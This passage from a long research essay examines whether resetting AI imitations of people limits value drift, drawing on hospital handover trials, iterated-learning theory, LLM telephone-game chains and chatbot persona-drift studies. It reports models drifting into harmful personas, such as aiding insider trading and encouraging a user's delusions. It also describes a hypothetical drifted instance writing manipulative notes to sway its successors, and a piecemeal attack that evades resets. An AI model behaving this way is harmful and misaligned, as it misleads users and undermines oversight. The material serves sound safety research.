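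The researchers tried to separate the effects of schedule and workload statistically, but the result depended on how they grouped workloads. When they treated the number of patients per resident as a continuous quantity, short shifts cut the risk of a serious error by 46 percent. When they sorted the workloads into four groups, short shifts cut it by 26 percent, and with three groups, short shifts raised it by 32 percent. The study had only six units, and schedule and workload changed together, so the data aren't enough to separate their effects.

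Some later accounts are more definite than this. *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts*, an announcement from Brigham and Women's Hospital, which helped lead the study, attributes the errors to the high number of patients. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, a French document on intensive care staffing, states that the difference between the schedules disappeared once the researchers adjusted for workload. Both explanations are possible, but the adjusted estimates range from a large benefit to a moderate harm.

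ROSTERS is also a weaker test of handovers than it first appears, because most patients on the long schedule changed doctors every evening anyway, when the day staff went home. The short schedule added an evening handover only for patients whose own resident would otherwise have stayed overnight. Every unit also had an established procedure for handovers before the trial began, so the results don't show what happens when handovers are improvised.

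### The wider evidence

Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients*, reviewed 108 studies, only eight of them randomised. Across the studies they could combine, shorter shifts were associated with about 11 percent lower odds of death within 30 days. Limits of 16 hours or less were associated with 16 percent lower odds.

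Those numbers favour short shifts, but they come mainly from studies without randomisation, many of which compared hospitals before and after a change in the rules. Improvements in medicine over the same period may explain the benefit. When the reviewers left out studies that covered more than five years, the benefit outside surgery disappeared. In the randomised trials alone, the risk of death was 2 percent higher with shorter shifts, which is close to no effect.

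The review found no clear effect on complications either. It mentions two randomised trials in which shorter shifts were associated with fewer serious errors in intensive care, though the main result of ROSTERS was the opposite. A smaller experiment with intensive care residents, cited in the French guidelines, compared shifts of 12, 16 and 24 hours and found no difference in harm to patients or in continuity of care.

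Handovers could still be harmful even if the overall result is near zero. Shorter shifts change at least two things at once, and the benefit of more sleep may roughly cancel the harm from passing patients on. The 16-hour rule was meant to give residents more rest, but in one trial in the review, residents under the rule made more handovers and thought that the quality and continuity of care had declined.

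An operator who replaces tired emulations with rested copies would get a similar mixture. With enough hardware, though, the operator could avoid the extra workload in ROSTERS by starting more copies, whereas a hospital would have to find and train more doctors.

The effect on learning is harder to avoid. A surgeon who goes home on time may miss the end of a case, and one study in the review found that fewer residents followed up on their operations after European rules shortened their hours. In six studies of general surgeons, residents seemed to perform fewer operations, but the difference could have been due to chance. Test scores mostly stayed the same. These losses are small compared with what a reset would cause, because a resident who misses one operation still remembers the others.

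### Handing over to a copy of oneself

Handovers in the relay and the hospitals were between different people, whereas after a reset the same person takes over from herself. That should make some things easier, because she uses the same abbreviations, organises code the same way, and knows what she would bother to write down. The inventor of the relay expected the delays to be much worse between programmers with very different styles. The participant who described the ten-page documents said the whole game felt like working with himself over time, as when he returned to a dropped project without good notes.

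Copies of the same person are at a disadvantage when the notes contain a mistake. A new doctor may question a diagnosis because she was trained differently from the doctor who made it. In the 41-player chain, the faulty line got past people with different habits and educations, and a chain of copies would have lacked even that variety.

Hospital handovers are also less disruptive than resets. The resident who takes over at night may have treated the same patient two days earlier. She can examine the patient herself, ask a nurse who has been there all day, or call the colleague who has just left, whereas a fresh instance can't question its predecessor.

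These studies measured unsolved problems, readers' ratings, deaths and errors, but not anyone's values. They are therefore evidence about the drawbacks of short episodes, not about whether short episodes protect against drift. Trials of working hours couldn't measure that protection anyway, because a night's sleep restores a doctor's attention but doesn't erase her memories. A resident who has grown callous over a hard winter will still be callous the next morning, whether her last shift lasted 16 hours or 28.

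## How messages change when each carrier starts afresh

Ought's relay and the hospital trials measured the results of handovers. Psychologists also use transmission chains to study how the message itself changes. In a transmission chain, one person reads a text or studies some examples and then produces their own version. The next person sees only that version and produces another, and so on. Nobody after the first person has seen the original, so each of them is like a fresh instance that has only its predecessor's notes.

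In his 1932 book *Remembering*, Frederic Bartlett introduced the method of passing material along chains of people, using Native American folk tales and descriptions of sporting events. Details disappeared, and what people remembered depended on what they already knew. Researchers now call this kind of process iterated learning, because each person learns from someone who learned in the same way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning* explains that people's biases can enter at each step both when they learn something and when they reproduce it.

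### Why the first message stops mattering

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proves where such a chain ends up under certain conditions. The paper is about how languages change, but its mathematics applies to any message whose reader has to work out what the writer had in mind.

A reader's *prior* is how probable they find each interpretation before they see the message, and their *posterior* is how probable they find it afterwards. Bayes' rule calculates the posterior by multiplying each interpretation's prior by the probability that someone who held that interpretation would have written this message, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

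If all readers share the same prior, follow Bayes' rule, and adopt each interpretation with a probability equal to its posterior, then the probability of a given interpretation approaches its prior probability far down the chain, whatever the first message was. The only other requirement is that readers can sometimes misunderstand each other.

For example, a manager wants the engineer auditing a bank's software to check payments code that the bank has retired (reading A). Engineers normally expect to check the code in daily use (reading B), so the engineer's priors are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The first instance has spoken to the manager and knows that A is right. Every later instance sees only the note from the instance before. Each note has a 90 percent chance of pointing to the reading its writer holds and a 10 percent chance of pointing to the other because of careless wording.

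If the second instance gets a note that points to A, its posterior for A is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

If the note points to B, the same calculation gives 0.03. The second instance therefore adopts A with probability 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.03, which is about 0.63. After two handovers the probability is 0.43, and after five it is 0.23. In general, after n handovers it is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.532ⁿ

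The second term shrinks by almost half each time, so the probability of A settles at 0.2, the value it would have had if the manager had never spoken to anyone.

To see why the chain stops there, imagine 1,000 such chains in which 200 instances currently hold A and 800 hold B. The A-holders write 180 notes pointing to A and 20 pointing to B. The B-holders write 80 pointing to A and 720 pointing to B. Of the 260 readers whose note points to A, 69 percent, or 180, adopt A. Of the 740 whose note points to B, just under 3 percent, or 20, adopt A, so there are again 200 A-holders. Any other starting mixture moves towards this one because, as Griffiths and Kalish explain, the first message is a single piece of information, while the prior acts again at every step.

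Clearer notes would only slow the drift. If they pointed to the right reading 99 percent of the time, the probability of A would still be 0.79 after five handovers, and its distance from 0.2 would halve about every eleven handovers. That might be good enough for a project with ten handovers, but the one-hour loop would have millions.

### When readers choose the likeliest reading

People don't necessarily choose in proportion to the posterior, although Griffiths and Kalish cite many experiments in which people come close. An engineer might instead choose whichever reading seems more likely. In the bank example, she then follows every note, because a note that points to A makes A more likely than B. The probability of A falls more slowly, but it now tends towards 0.5, and the prior no longer affects that limit.

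The operators could also show the manager's original instruction to every instance. Suppose its wording favours A as strongly as a note does, by nine to one. An engineer who reads only the instruction then gives A a probability of 0.69, so the chain returns to that level instead of 0.2.

| How each instance decides | After 1 handover | After 2 | After 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the posterior, from the note alone | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
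| Likeliest reading, from the note alone | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| In proportion to the posterior, from the note and the original instruction | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Likeliest reading, from the note and the original instruction | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

Surprisingly, the notes do harm in the last row. An engineer who always picks the likeliest reading would choose A every time if she saw only the original instruction. When she also sees the notes, one misleading note is enough to make her choose B, and she then writes notes that mislead her successors. In this example, the original instruction would have to favour A by more than 36 to one to protect the chain completely. So instances need to have the original attached to the notes and to trust it much more than they trust the notes.

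Always choosing the most likely reading can also turn a slight preference into a strong one. Suppose the engineer finds B slightly more natural than A, at 51 to 49, and half of all notes fit both readings equally well. She picks B every time she gets one of these notes. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula for this case, about 92 percent of instances eventually hold B. Any prior for B between 50 and 90 percent would give the same result.

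Experiments have found this kind of amplification in people. When a word has several inconsistent meanings, learners tend to make its use more regular, and even a weak tendency can make a language regular after enough people have passed it on.

### What this implies for a snapshot

The conclusions here about human imitations are inferred from the theory, but one of its assumptions fits resets unusually well. Griffiths and Kalish had to assume that all learners share a prior, and instances that start from the same snapshot do, though different people never quite do.

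Their notion of a prior is also broad, covering everything that affects how easily someone adopts an idea, such as knowledge of other subjects and the limits of working memory. For an imitation, it would presumably include the person's education, temperament and values, and perhaps their mood on the day of the snapshot.

If the theory applies, a chain of instances should keep returning to the snapshot's own dispositions, which would limit drift. Suppose one instance becomes convinced of something that the original person would give only a 2 percent chance, and it writes notes that are 90 percent reliable. The next instance has about a 14 percent chance of sharing the conviction, and the one after that has a 3.5 percent chance.

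But the same numbers apply to a true discovery that the original person would have found equally surprising. The calculation depends only on how easily the snapshot accepts an idea, not on whether the idea is true. So the pull that protects the snapshot's values also wears away what earlier instances learned, and the most unexpected lessons disappear fastest. Even if an instance notices one of the person's prejudices and records it in the notes, the correction will tend to fade.

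This erosion has limits outside the example, where instances can see more than notes. A real engineer can open the bank's code and check whether a claimed bug exists. Theoretical work on iterated learning confirms that when learners' messages also depend on the world they describe, the chain's final state depends on the world as well as on the prior. Claims that an instance can check should therefore survive much better than the intentions of a manager who has gone home, or conclusions about what people ought to value. Operators who fear drift will mostly welcome the pull of values towards the snapshot. That pull is more of a problem for Leake's repeated week, because that chain is supposed to improve on the user's first opinions.

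The theory also assumes that every reader knows how reliable the notes are. It doesn't cover an instance that has changed and, like the plotter in the one-hour loop, deliberately writes whatever will persuade its successors. An argument that exploits the readers' weaknesses effectively has a high prior, because they will accept it easily.

### What people gain and lose by passing on theories

At least one experiment supports the prediction. Each person learned the relationship between two quantities from examples the previous person had produced, and the chains moved towards the relationship that people found most natural.

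The outcome depends on what people pass on. In a similar task, groups whose members handed over only examples did no better than single learners, but groups whose members could hand over their whole theory of how the two quantities were related eventually learned the right answer.

A physical task gave a less encouraging result. Researchers in France asked 140 people, in chains of five, to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as quickly as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. Each person had five attempts and passed on their last two designs with their times. In half the chains, people could also pass on a written theory of what made the wheel fast.

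In the chains without theories, the average speed of the wheel, which was slow by design, rose from about 124 to 146 metres per hour, close to the maximum of about 154. But the last people in the chains understood the wheel no better than the first, averaging 4.5 on a ten-question test compared with 4.6 at the start.

Passing on theories didn't make the wheels noticeably faster or slower, but it narrowed what people tried. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where its centre of mass is when it starts. Most people who wrote a relevant theory mentioned only one of these factors. Their successors mostly built wheels that fitted the theory, and came to understand that factor better and the other one worse than people who had inherited no theory. With only two factors, the gain and the loss cancelled out. The researchers thought a theory about one factor would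 do more harm in a problem with many factors, since it could hide all the others.

An instance could inherit its predecessor's blind spots in the same way, even when every sentence in the notes is true. Handing over a working design with a measured result avoids some of this, because the next instance can try changes without first accepting an explanation. Participants in these chains also produced an invention they didn't understand, which Yudkowsky doubts short-lived workers could do. However, a wheel with four weights is far simpler than Hessian-free optimization, and each participant could test a new design within minutes.

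Written messages can also work well. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) had people play unfamiliar video games in chains of eight. Each player had two lives and left a message for the next. Later players got further and wasted fewer moves, and the chains improved about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. The messages described how the game worked, which goals to pursue, which dangers to avoid and which strategies had succeeded.

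### Fifty rewrites by a language model

Language models make it easy to run much longer chains. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) took 20 texts written by people and passed each one through chains of 50 fresh model instances. They tested six models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3. Depending on the chain, the model was asked to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. They ran every combination of text, model and task five times, for a total of 1,800 chains.

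After each step, software measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was. Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, fell quickly to almost zero. When the models only rephrased the text, positivity stayed roughly the same, but it changed more in the two freer tasks. On average, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 shortened the texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them.

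To find out where a property was heading, the researchers drew a straight line that predicted its final value from its initial value:

final value = I + s × initial value

If the slope s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves every text towards I/(1 − s), called an attractor. The closer s is to zero, the stronger the pull. In the bank example, which has the same form, each handover multiplies the probability of A by 0.532 and adds 0.0936, so the attractor is 0.0936/(1 − 0.532) = 0.2.

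The researchers found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property, but any slope between −1 and 1 counts as one, however weak the pull. The differences in strength are more informative. Continuing a text produced a stronger pull than writing something inspired by it, and rephrasing produced the weakest. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties. For handover notes, this suggests that "copy these findings and add yours" is a safer instruction than "write whatever the next instance needs to know", though the experiment did not include problem-solving tasks.

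The first step was often a poor guide to the rest. In one task, Mistral's text was less toxic than the smaller Llama 3's after one step but much more toxic after nine. Operators who find one handover faithful would therefore know little about later ones.

Some properties of a message change mostly at the first rewrite. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tested whether claims sound more or less certain than in the source after being rewritten up to five times in a chain. In scientific texts, certainty shifted sharply in both directions at the first rewrite and then hardly changed. If the same is true of handover notes, a tentative finding can be presented as established fact after the first handover, and shortening the chain wouldn't help.

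Other chains never settle. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that repeated paraphrasing or translation can make a text cycle or drift further and further, depending on the model and the text.

Most of these experiments can't show whether a message became less useful. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) points out that research on such chains has mostly used translations and social content rather than facts that a program can check. It also mentions one study in which models passed a delegated task from one to the next, and accuracy collapsed within five stages.

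### Notes about rules that nobody has worked out yet

In a recent experiment with checkable facts, *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials, one button starts a timer, and the other completes the operation, but only if the player has made one further move first. The game explains none of this. Players score from 0 to 5. The layout changes after every life, so the next player can reuse a rule but not a sequence of moves that worked before.

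Liu had six language models play each game in two ways. In one, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. That is enough room in principle, because the designer fit all the rules into a note within the limit, and every model averaged at least 4.6 when given that note.

All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent, by 19 to 48 percent. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had done after four lives. For the other two, it did about as well as the single agent had done after two and a half or three.

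Further chains with the same games showed where the loss came from. For GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the two strongest models, the average scores in the last four lives were as follows, on the ten games where its loss was largest:

| What each player starts with | What the writer of the note could read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The full record of every life so far | 3.47 |
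| The full record of earlier lives | (no note) | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of earlier lives | (no note) | 4.24 |

In the games where there was most to recover, replacing the agent did not lower the score, since a fresh agent with the full record did as well as one that had been there throughout. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered the score by about 0.8 points, and basing each note on the previous one lowered it by 1.8 points, the largest loss. Across all 56 games, giving the writer the full record raised the score from 3.77 to 4.16, while the single agent scored 4.41.

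*Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) analyses the effect of a size limit mathematically. If a message can carry only R bits of information, no wording can bring the average error below a certain minimum. Liu's chains were far from that limit, since better-informed writers did far more with the same 300 characters.

Liu's explanation is that notes contain conclusions. When a rule takes several lives to work out, no single player can reach the conclusion, and none knows which observations to write down. The chains lost nothing in games that one agent could solve within two lives. Telling the writers to revise the old note, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference. Longer notes helped a lot, probably because they had room for raw observations.

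When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note did too in 89 percent of cases. A missing fact appeared in the next note only 14 percent of the time, and a wrong one was corrected only 16 percent of the time. Even 89 percent is low for a long project, because at that rate a fact has about a 44 percent chance of staying correct through seven handovers in a row. These players also achieved that rate while able to check their notes against the game.

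Operators who reset an imitation could keep a full record for whoever writes the next note, as Liu advised. This might limit drift as well as preserve learning. Liu's records contained what the players saw and did but not their reasoning, so a later writer could draw its own conclusions instead of inheriting those of an instance that had drifted. As in the one-hour loop, there would be too little time to read, because no engineer could read the record of a 10,000-hour audit at the end of an eight-hour day.

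## Language models imitating people: drift in long conversations and the effect of restarting

Messages can change as fresh instances pass them along, but an imitation can also change within a single instance. This is easy to observe in language models because researchers can ask a model the same question at several points in a conversation, then restart it with one thing changed.

### A person in a prompt

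The usual way to make a language model imitate someone is to put material about them in its context window, with an instruction to answer as they would. The material may be a short description, an interview or the person's own writing. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. The snapshot is therefore the weights plus the text, and every new conversation that opens with the same text restarts from it.

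In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) imitated 1,052 American adults this way. Their current results come from a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. Participants also took the General Social Survey, a widely used questionnaire on American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The model then predicted each person's answers from different kinds of material.

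| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People repeated only about four in five of their own answers, so we shouldn't expect an imitation to do much better. Imitations given only basic facts about a person did hardly better than guessing the most common answer. Those given the interview closed half the gap between that guess and the person's own consistency, and those given both the interview and the survey closed two thirds of it.

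The imitations predicted people's actions less well than their opinions. In five games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with another player, the interviews didn't help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed imitations were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. The imitations' choices were too close to the ones that earned the most money. This is discouraging for relying on an imitation's values, because how someone treats a stranger when it costs them money is closer to what matters than their survey answers.

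These imitations accumulate no experience, since each new run starts with the same interview. They also need surprisingly little information about the person. When the researchers removed 80 percent of the transcript at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. The model fills in the rest, and how it does so varies between models. Opus 5.5 tended to make imitations of people with similar backgrounds too alike, while the older GPT-4o showed little of this problem. The snapshot therefore changes if an operator keeps the interview but lets the developer replace the model.

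### Eight rounds with another chatbot

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how long a chatbot keeps following its system prompt, the text that sets its role or rules before a conversation starts. They gave two copies of the same chatbot different system prompts and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. For example, one copy had to reply in French and the other be joyful about everything.

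For each round, the researchers then replaced the last message to the French-speaking copy with a test question and had it reply again. A short program scored the new reply from 0 to 1, in this case by how likely the text was to be French. This scoring method limited the test to instructions that a program can check. The 100 system prompts covered characters, languages, answer formats, facts to remember and multiple-choice answers.

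In 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each copy followed its own prompt less and less as the conversation went on. It also gradually adopted the other copy's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 also drifted within eight rounds. Both models date from 2023, so newer ones may follow their prompts for longer.

Li and colleagues suspected that attention caused the drift. To produce each word, a language model gives every earlier word in the context window a weight, and the weights add up to one. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the system prompt's share of this weight stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one reply to the next.

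That only shows that attention decay and drift happen together. Li and colleagues also tested whether one causes the other by artificially increasing attention to the prompt, which reduced the drift. This is decent support, but extra attention to the prompt might reduce drift whatever its cause. Some later work treats attention decay as the established cause, but Li and colleagues called it a hypothesis.

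### Locating the drift inside a model

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in the internal activity of three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had the models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activity for each character. The main difference between characters was how closely they resembled the helpful assistant that chatbots play by default. They used this difference to define a direction in a model's activity, the "Assistant Axis", and to calculate how far any reply was from the default.

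The researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed close to the default when they helped with code or writing, but moved far from it in conversations about a user's emotional problems or the nature of AI. All three models did this, whichever of three other models played the user.

Some of the results were dangerous. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user who believed they were uncovering AI consciousness, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. In a separate test, the researchers had Qwen reply once in character, measured its distance from the default assistant persona, and then asked a harmful question. Greater distance correlated with more harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52 across the models). But the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the default, and the demon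 gave harmful answers more often. Operators can therefore use distance to detect a change of persona, but they still have to find out what the new persona is.

An imitation of a person is a character, so it may start at some distance from the model's default assistant persona. When the researchers asked Qwen to be an economist and then asked where it came from, it replied that it was a language model built by Alibaba. After they shifted its internal activity away from the assistant persona, it said it was born in São Paulo. A convincing imitation may have to operate away from that persona, where these models behave less predictably.

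An imitation could also drift towards the model's default assistant persona. In another conversation, Qwen was playing an information broker who helped with insider trading, and ordinary requests for explanations gradually pulled it back to the default. That drift was welcome, but an imitation of a bank's engineer that answers technical questions all day might slowly turn into a standard chatbot, polite and competent but without the engineer's judgement.

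### The latest message or the whole conversation

Lu and colleagues found that where the model's reply fell on the axis depended largely on the user's latest message. The content of that message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. This differs from a random walk, in which the distance from the start depends on every earlier step.

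In the insider-trading conversation, for example, Qwen had consistently given unethical advice, but after enough ordinary questions it refused the next harmful request, for a fake passport, in half of the runs. A person whose values had changed wouldn't usually regain them because somebody asked for help with routine research.

But the latest message depends on the conversation before it. Someone who has discussed machine consciousness for an hour will write things that hardly anyone would open with. The 2024 study better separates the influence of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation, because the model answers the same kind of test question at every round. In that study, history mattered even when the latest message didn't become more extreme. Both influences are probably real, though the two studies used different models and measured different things.

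This limits what a reset can do. A fresh instance has none of the old conversation, but if the next message is as emotional as the last, it may behave in much the same way. A limit on the number of turns helps partly because it ends the conversation before the user sends such messages.

### Starting again with everything in one message

Chat software gives the model the whole conversation each time it replies. If an operator gives a fresh instance the full transcript, the new instance will carry on as the old one would have. All the drift within a conversation is in the text, so a restart helps only if the operator leaves some of the text out.

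In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) show why it can be worth leaving text out of a model's context. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, giving the instructions either all in one message or in pieces over several. Performance was 39 percent lower on average in the longer conversations. Models didn't recover once they had taken a wrong turn. They lost some ability, but the larger problem was that their results became much less reliable.

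A user who notices this can collect all the requirements into one message and start a new conversation. This returns the model to the situation in which it performed best, without its earlier wrong answers. How well this works depends on the new message, since any requirement the user leaves out is lost. Researchers have tried to automate the decision to restart. *ERGO*, a method cited in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), guides resets using entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next words.

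There is some dispute about what goes wrong. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can still do the tasks but misjudge what the user means. They report that a method designed to correct this misjudgment significantly reduces the loss in performance. If they are right, a restart may help mainly because it makes the user state the whole request clearly, and a good clarification in the old conversation might work as well.

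All of these results concern performance, such as misreading a request for a program, and don't show that a model's values have changed. They are still useful for handover notes. Like the earlier finding that instances need the original instruction, they suggest that operators can pass on what people asked for and leave out the previous instance's answers. But the next instance then also loses the good answers, which in a long project are most of what the previous instance produced.

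### Microsoft's five-turn limit

Chat products have already tried short episodes. In February 2023, Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its search engine Bing. GeekWire reported that a conversation with it unsettled the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose so much that he couldn't sleep. Microsoft said such problems tended to come in sessions of 15 or more questions. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* lists two causes that Microsoft proposed: long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Copying the user's tone resembles what happened with the chatbot that picked up its partner's instruction.

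Microsoft responded by limiting sessions to five turns, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that the context had to be cleared at the end of each session so that the model wouldn't get confused. The company said that most users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit still drew a backlash on social media, and within days Microsoft promised to bring back longer chats.

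| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft raised Bing Chat's session limit sixfold in fifteen weeks, to twice the length at which it had first noticed the trouble. The company attributed the increase to its engineers' progress on quality. In April 2024, it removed the limit for business customers of Copilot for Microsoft 365, its assistant for office software (Microsoft, 2024). The dates and limits for Bing Chat come from Comeau's *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (2023), Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

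The first limit was cautious, set at a third of the length at which problems tended to appear. It was easy to introduce because it required no understanding of the cause, but it was unpopular with people who wanted long conversations. Anyone who plans to protect a commercial imitation with short episodes can expect the same pressure, because the operator deals with the limit's drawbacks every day and never sees the incidents it prevents.

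### OpenAI and long conversations

OpenAI continued to allow long conversations and tried to make them safer. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew. For example, the model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that broke its rules.

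The company then retrained the model, added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and began sending some sensitive conversations to a different model partway through. This last change is almost the opposite of a reset, because it replaces the model but keeps the conversation. It should help if the old model was the problem, but the new model still receives all the text that made the old one drift.

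In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95 percent reliable in long conversations selected because they were likely to cause failures. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), it reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by a further 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and 16 percent in cases of harm to others. These are the company's own tests, and it warns that its measurements may not be comparable over time.

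The 2026 update also addressed a risk of starting a new conversation. Someone may reveal a harmful intention in one conversation and make a related request in another, where it looks innocent. OpenAI therefore introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry warning signs into later conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious concern.

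An imitation that restarts every morning has the same weakness. Suppose somebody asks the imitation of the bank's engineer for one harmless detail of the login system each day. After a month they may have enough to break in, but no copy has received more than one request. An imitation that ran for the whole month would probably become suspicious.

OpenAI's summaries resemble handover notes with strict limits on who writes them and what they may contain. These limits make it harder for an instance that has drifted to influence its successors. However, in more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a false warning about a person could affect that person's later conversations.

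### Ways to avoid a restart

Repeating the instructions is the simplest alternative. In Li and colleagues' tests, it worked better than the other methods in later rounds, but it takes up space in the context window. The average interview in the study of 1,052 people has about 6,500 words, so repeating one before each of 100 messages would add about 650,000 words. A summary would take up much less space. When Park and colleagues replaced the interviews with bullet points, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

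Another method runs the model twice for each word, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

new probability ∝ p(without) × [p(with) / p(without)]^α

Suppose a French word has a probability of 0.1 without the prompt and 0.2 with it. If α is 2, the word's weight becomes 0.1 × (0.2/0.1)² = 0.4 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The method worked very well in the first round but poorly later, and it roughly doubles the computation.

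Li and colleagues' own method, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. If the prompt has 4 percent of the attention and k is 0.5, its share rises to 20 percent. Split-softmax worked best early in the conversation. With all three methods, making the model follow its prompt more closely lowered its score on a test of general knowledge, so an operator can't simply strengthen them until the drift disappears.

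Lu and colleagues instead corrected the model's internal activity only when it moved too far from the assistant. If h is the activity at one layer of the network, v is the direction of the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest permitted position, then

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along the axis. If v has length 1, τ is 10 and the current position is 7, the formula adds 3 units toward the assistant. If the position is 12, the formula changes nothing.

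This "activation capping" reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts designed to make the model play a harmful character, without lowering its overall performance on four tests of ability. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, so many would still work with it. The researchers chose their settings using these same tests, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is. When they replayed several conversations that had gone wrong, capping prevented the worst replies.

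Activation capping is appealing for imitations because it limits drift without erasing what an instance has learned. But a cap that holds the model close to the assistant persona would interfere with imitating a person. Operators would need to find one or more directions that represent that person's values, and Lu and colleagues leave such richer profiles to future work. Their method also requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it on models that lacked reasoning training and were well behind the best available. If Hanson is right that values aren't a small, separate part of a mind, a few directions may not capture them.

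Training the model to stay consistent avoids extra work during the conversation, and OpenAI's results suggest that it can help a lot. However, while OpenAI could write down how ChatGPT should respond to someone in distress, developers training an imitation in the same way would need to know how the person would respond after thousands of hours of similar work, and there are no records of that.

### How closely this resembles a change of values

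A chatbot's persona drifts in some of the ways that people change. The drift depends on who the chatbot is talking to and about what, can happen without anyone intending it, and can lead to behaviour the original character would have rejected. A chatbot that slowly adopts its partner's instructions looks a lot like a person who picks up their friends' opinions.

But a person learns from experience, while the weights of these models stay fixed throughout the conversation. If the drift comes from falling attention to the prompt, the model follows its role less closely but doesn't acquire new values. This is closer to an actor forgetting a character's accent after an hour on stage than to a person changing their politics over twenty years. The speed of the drift therefore doesn't carry over to emulations either, and the fact that eight rounds were enough to weaken a prompt in 2023 is no reason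 to restart an emulation after eight conversations.

The drift would be more like a person's if an imitation could keep learning, as Wyeth expects. Changes would then build up in the weights as well as the text, so operators would have to restore the original weights and clear the context window for a full reset.

Researchers could combine the existing methods to test more directly whether imitations drift over long conversations and whether restarting reverses the drift. They could build an imitation from an interview, give it several hundred turns of demanding work, and test it on the survey and the money games at regular intervals. Fresh copies would show how much its answers vary without any work, and the person's own later answers would show how much the person had changed. The researchers could then clear the conversation, give a new copy only the notes, and see whether its answers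 returned to where they started.

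## Long software tasks split among agents with fresh memory

Programmers already run language models on jobs too long for one context window, so they have had to decide what to keep when the window fills. They mostly use coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and read the results, repeating these steps until the job is done. Like a chatbot, a coding agent only partly resembles a human imitation, because developers train it on many people's text and then train it further to be helpful and finish tasks. But it has to continue a long project from one limited stretch of memory to the next, as an imitation would under resets.

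### Summarise and continue, or start again from files

An agent's context window holds its instructions, every file it has opened, the output of every command and its own earlier messages. On a long job this material eventually fills the window, and the agent's performance often declines before then.

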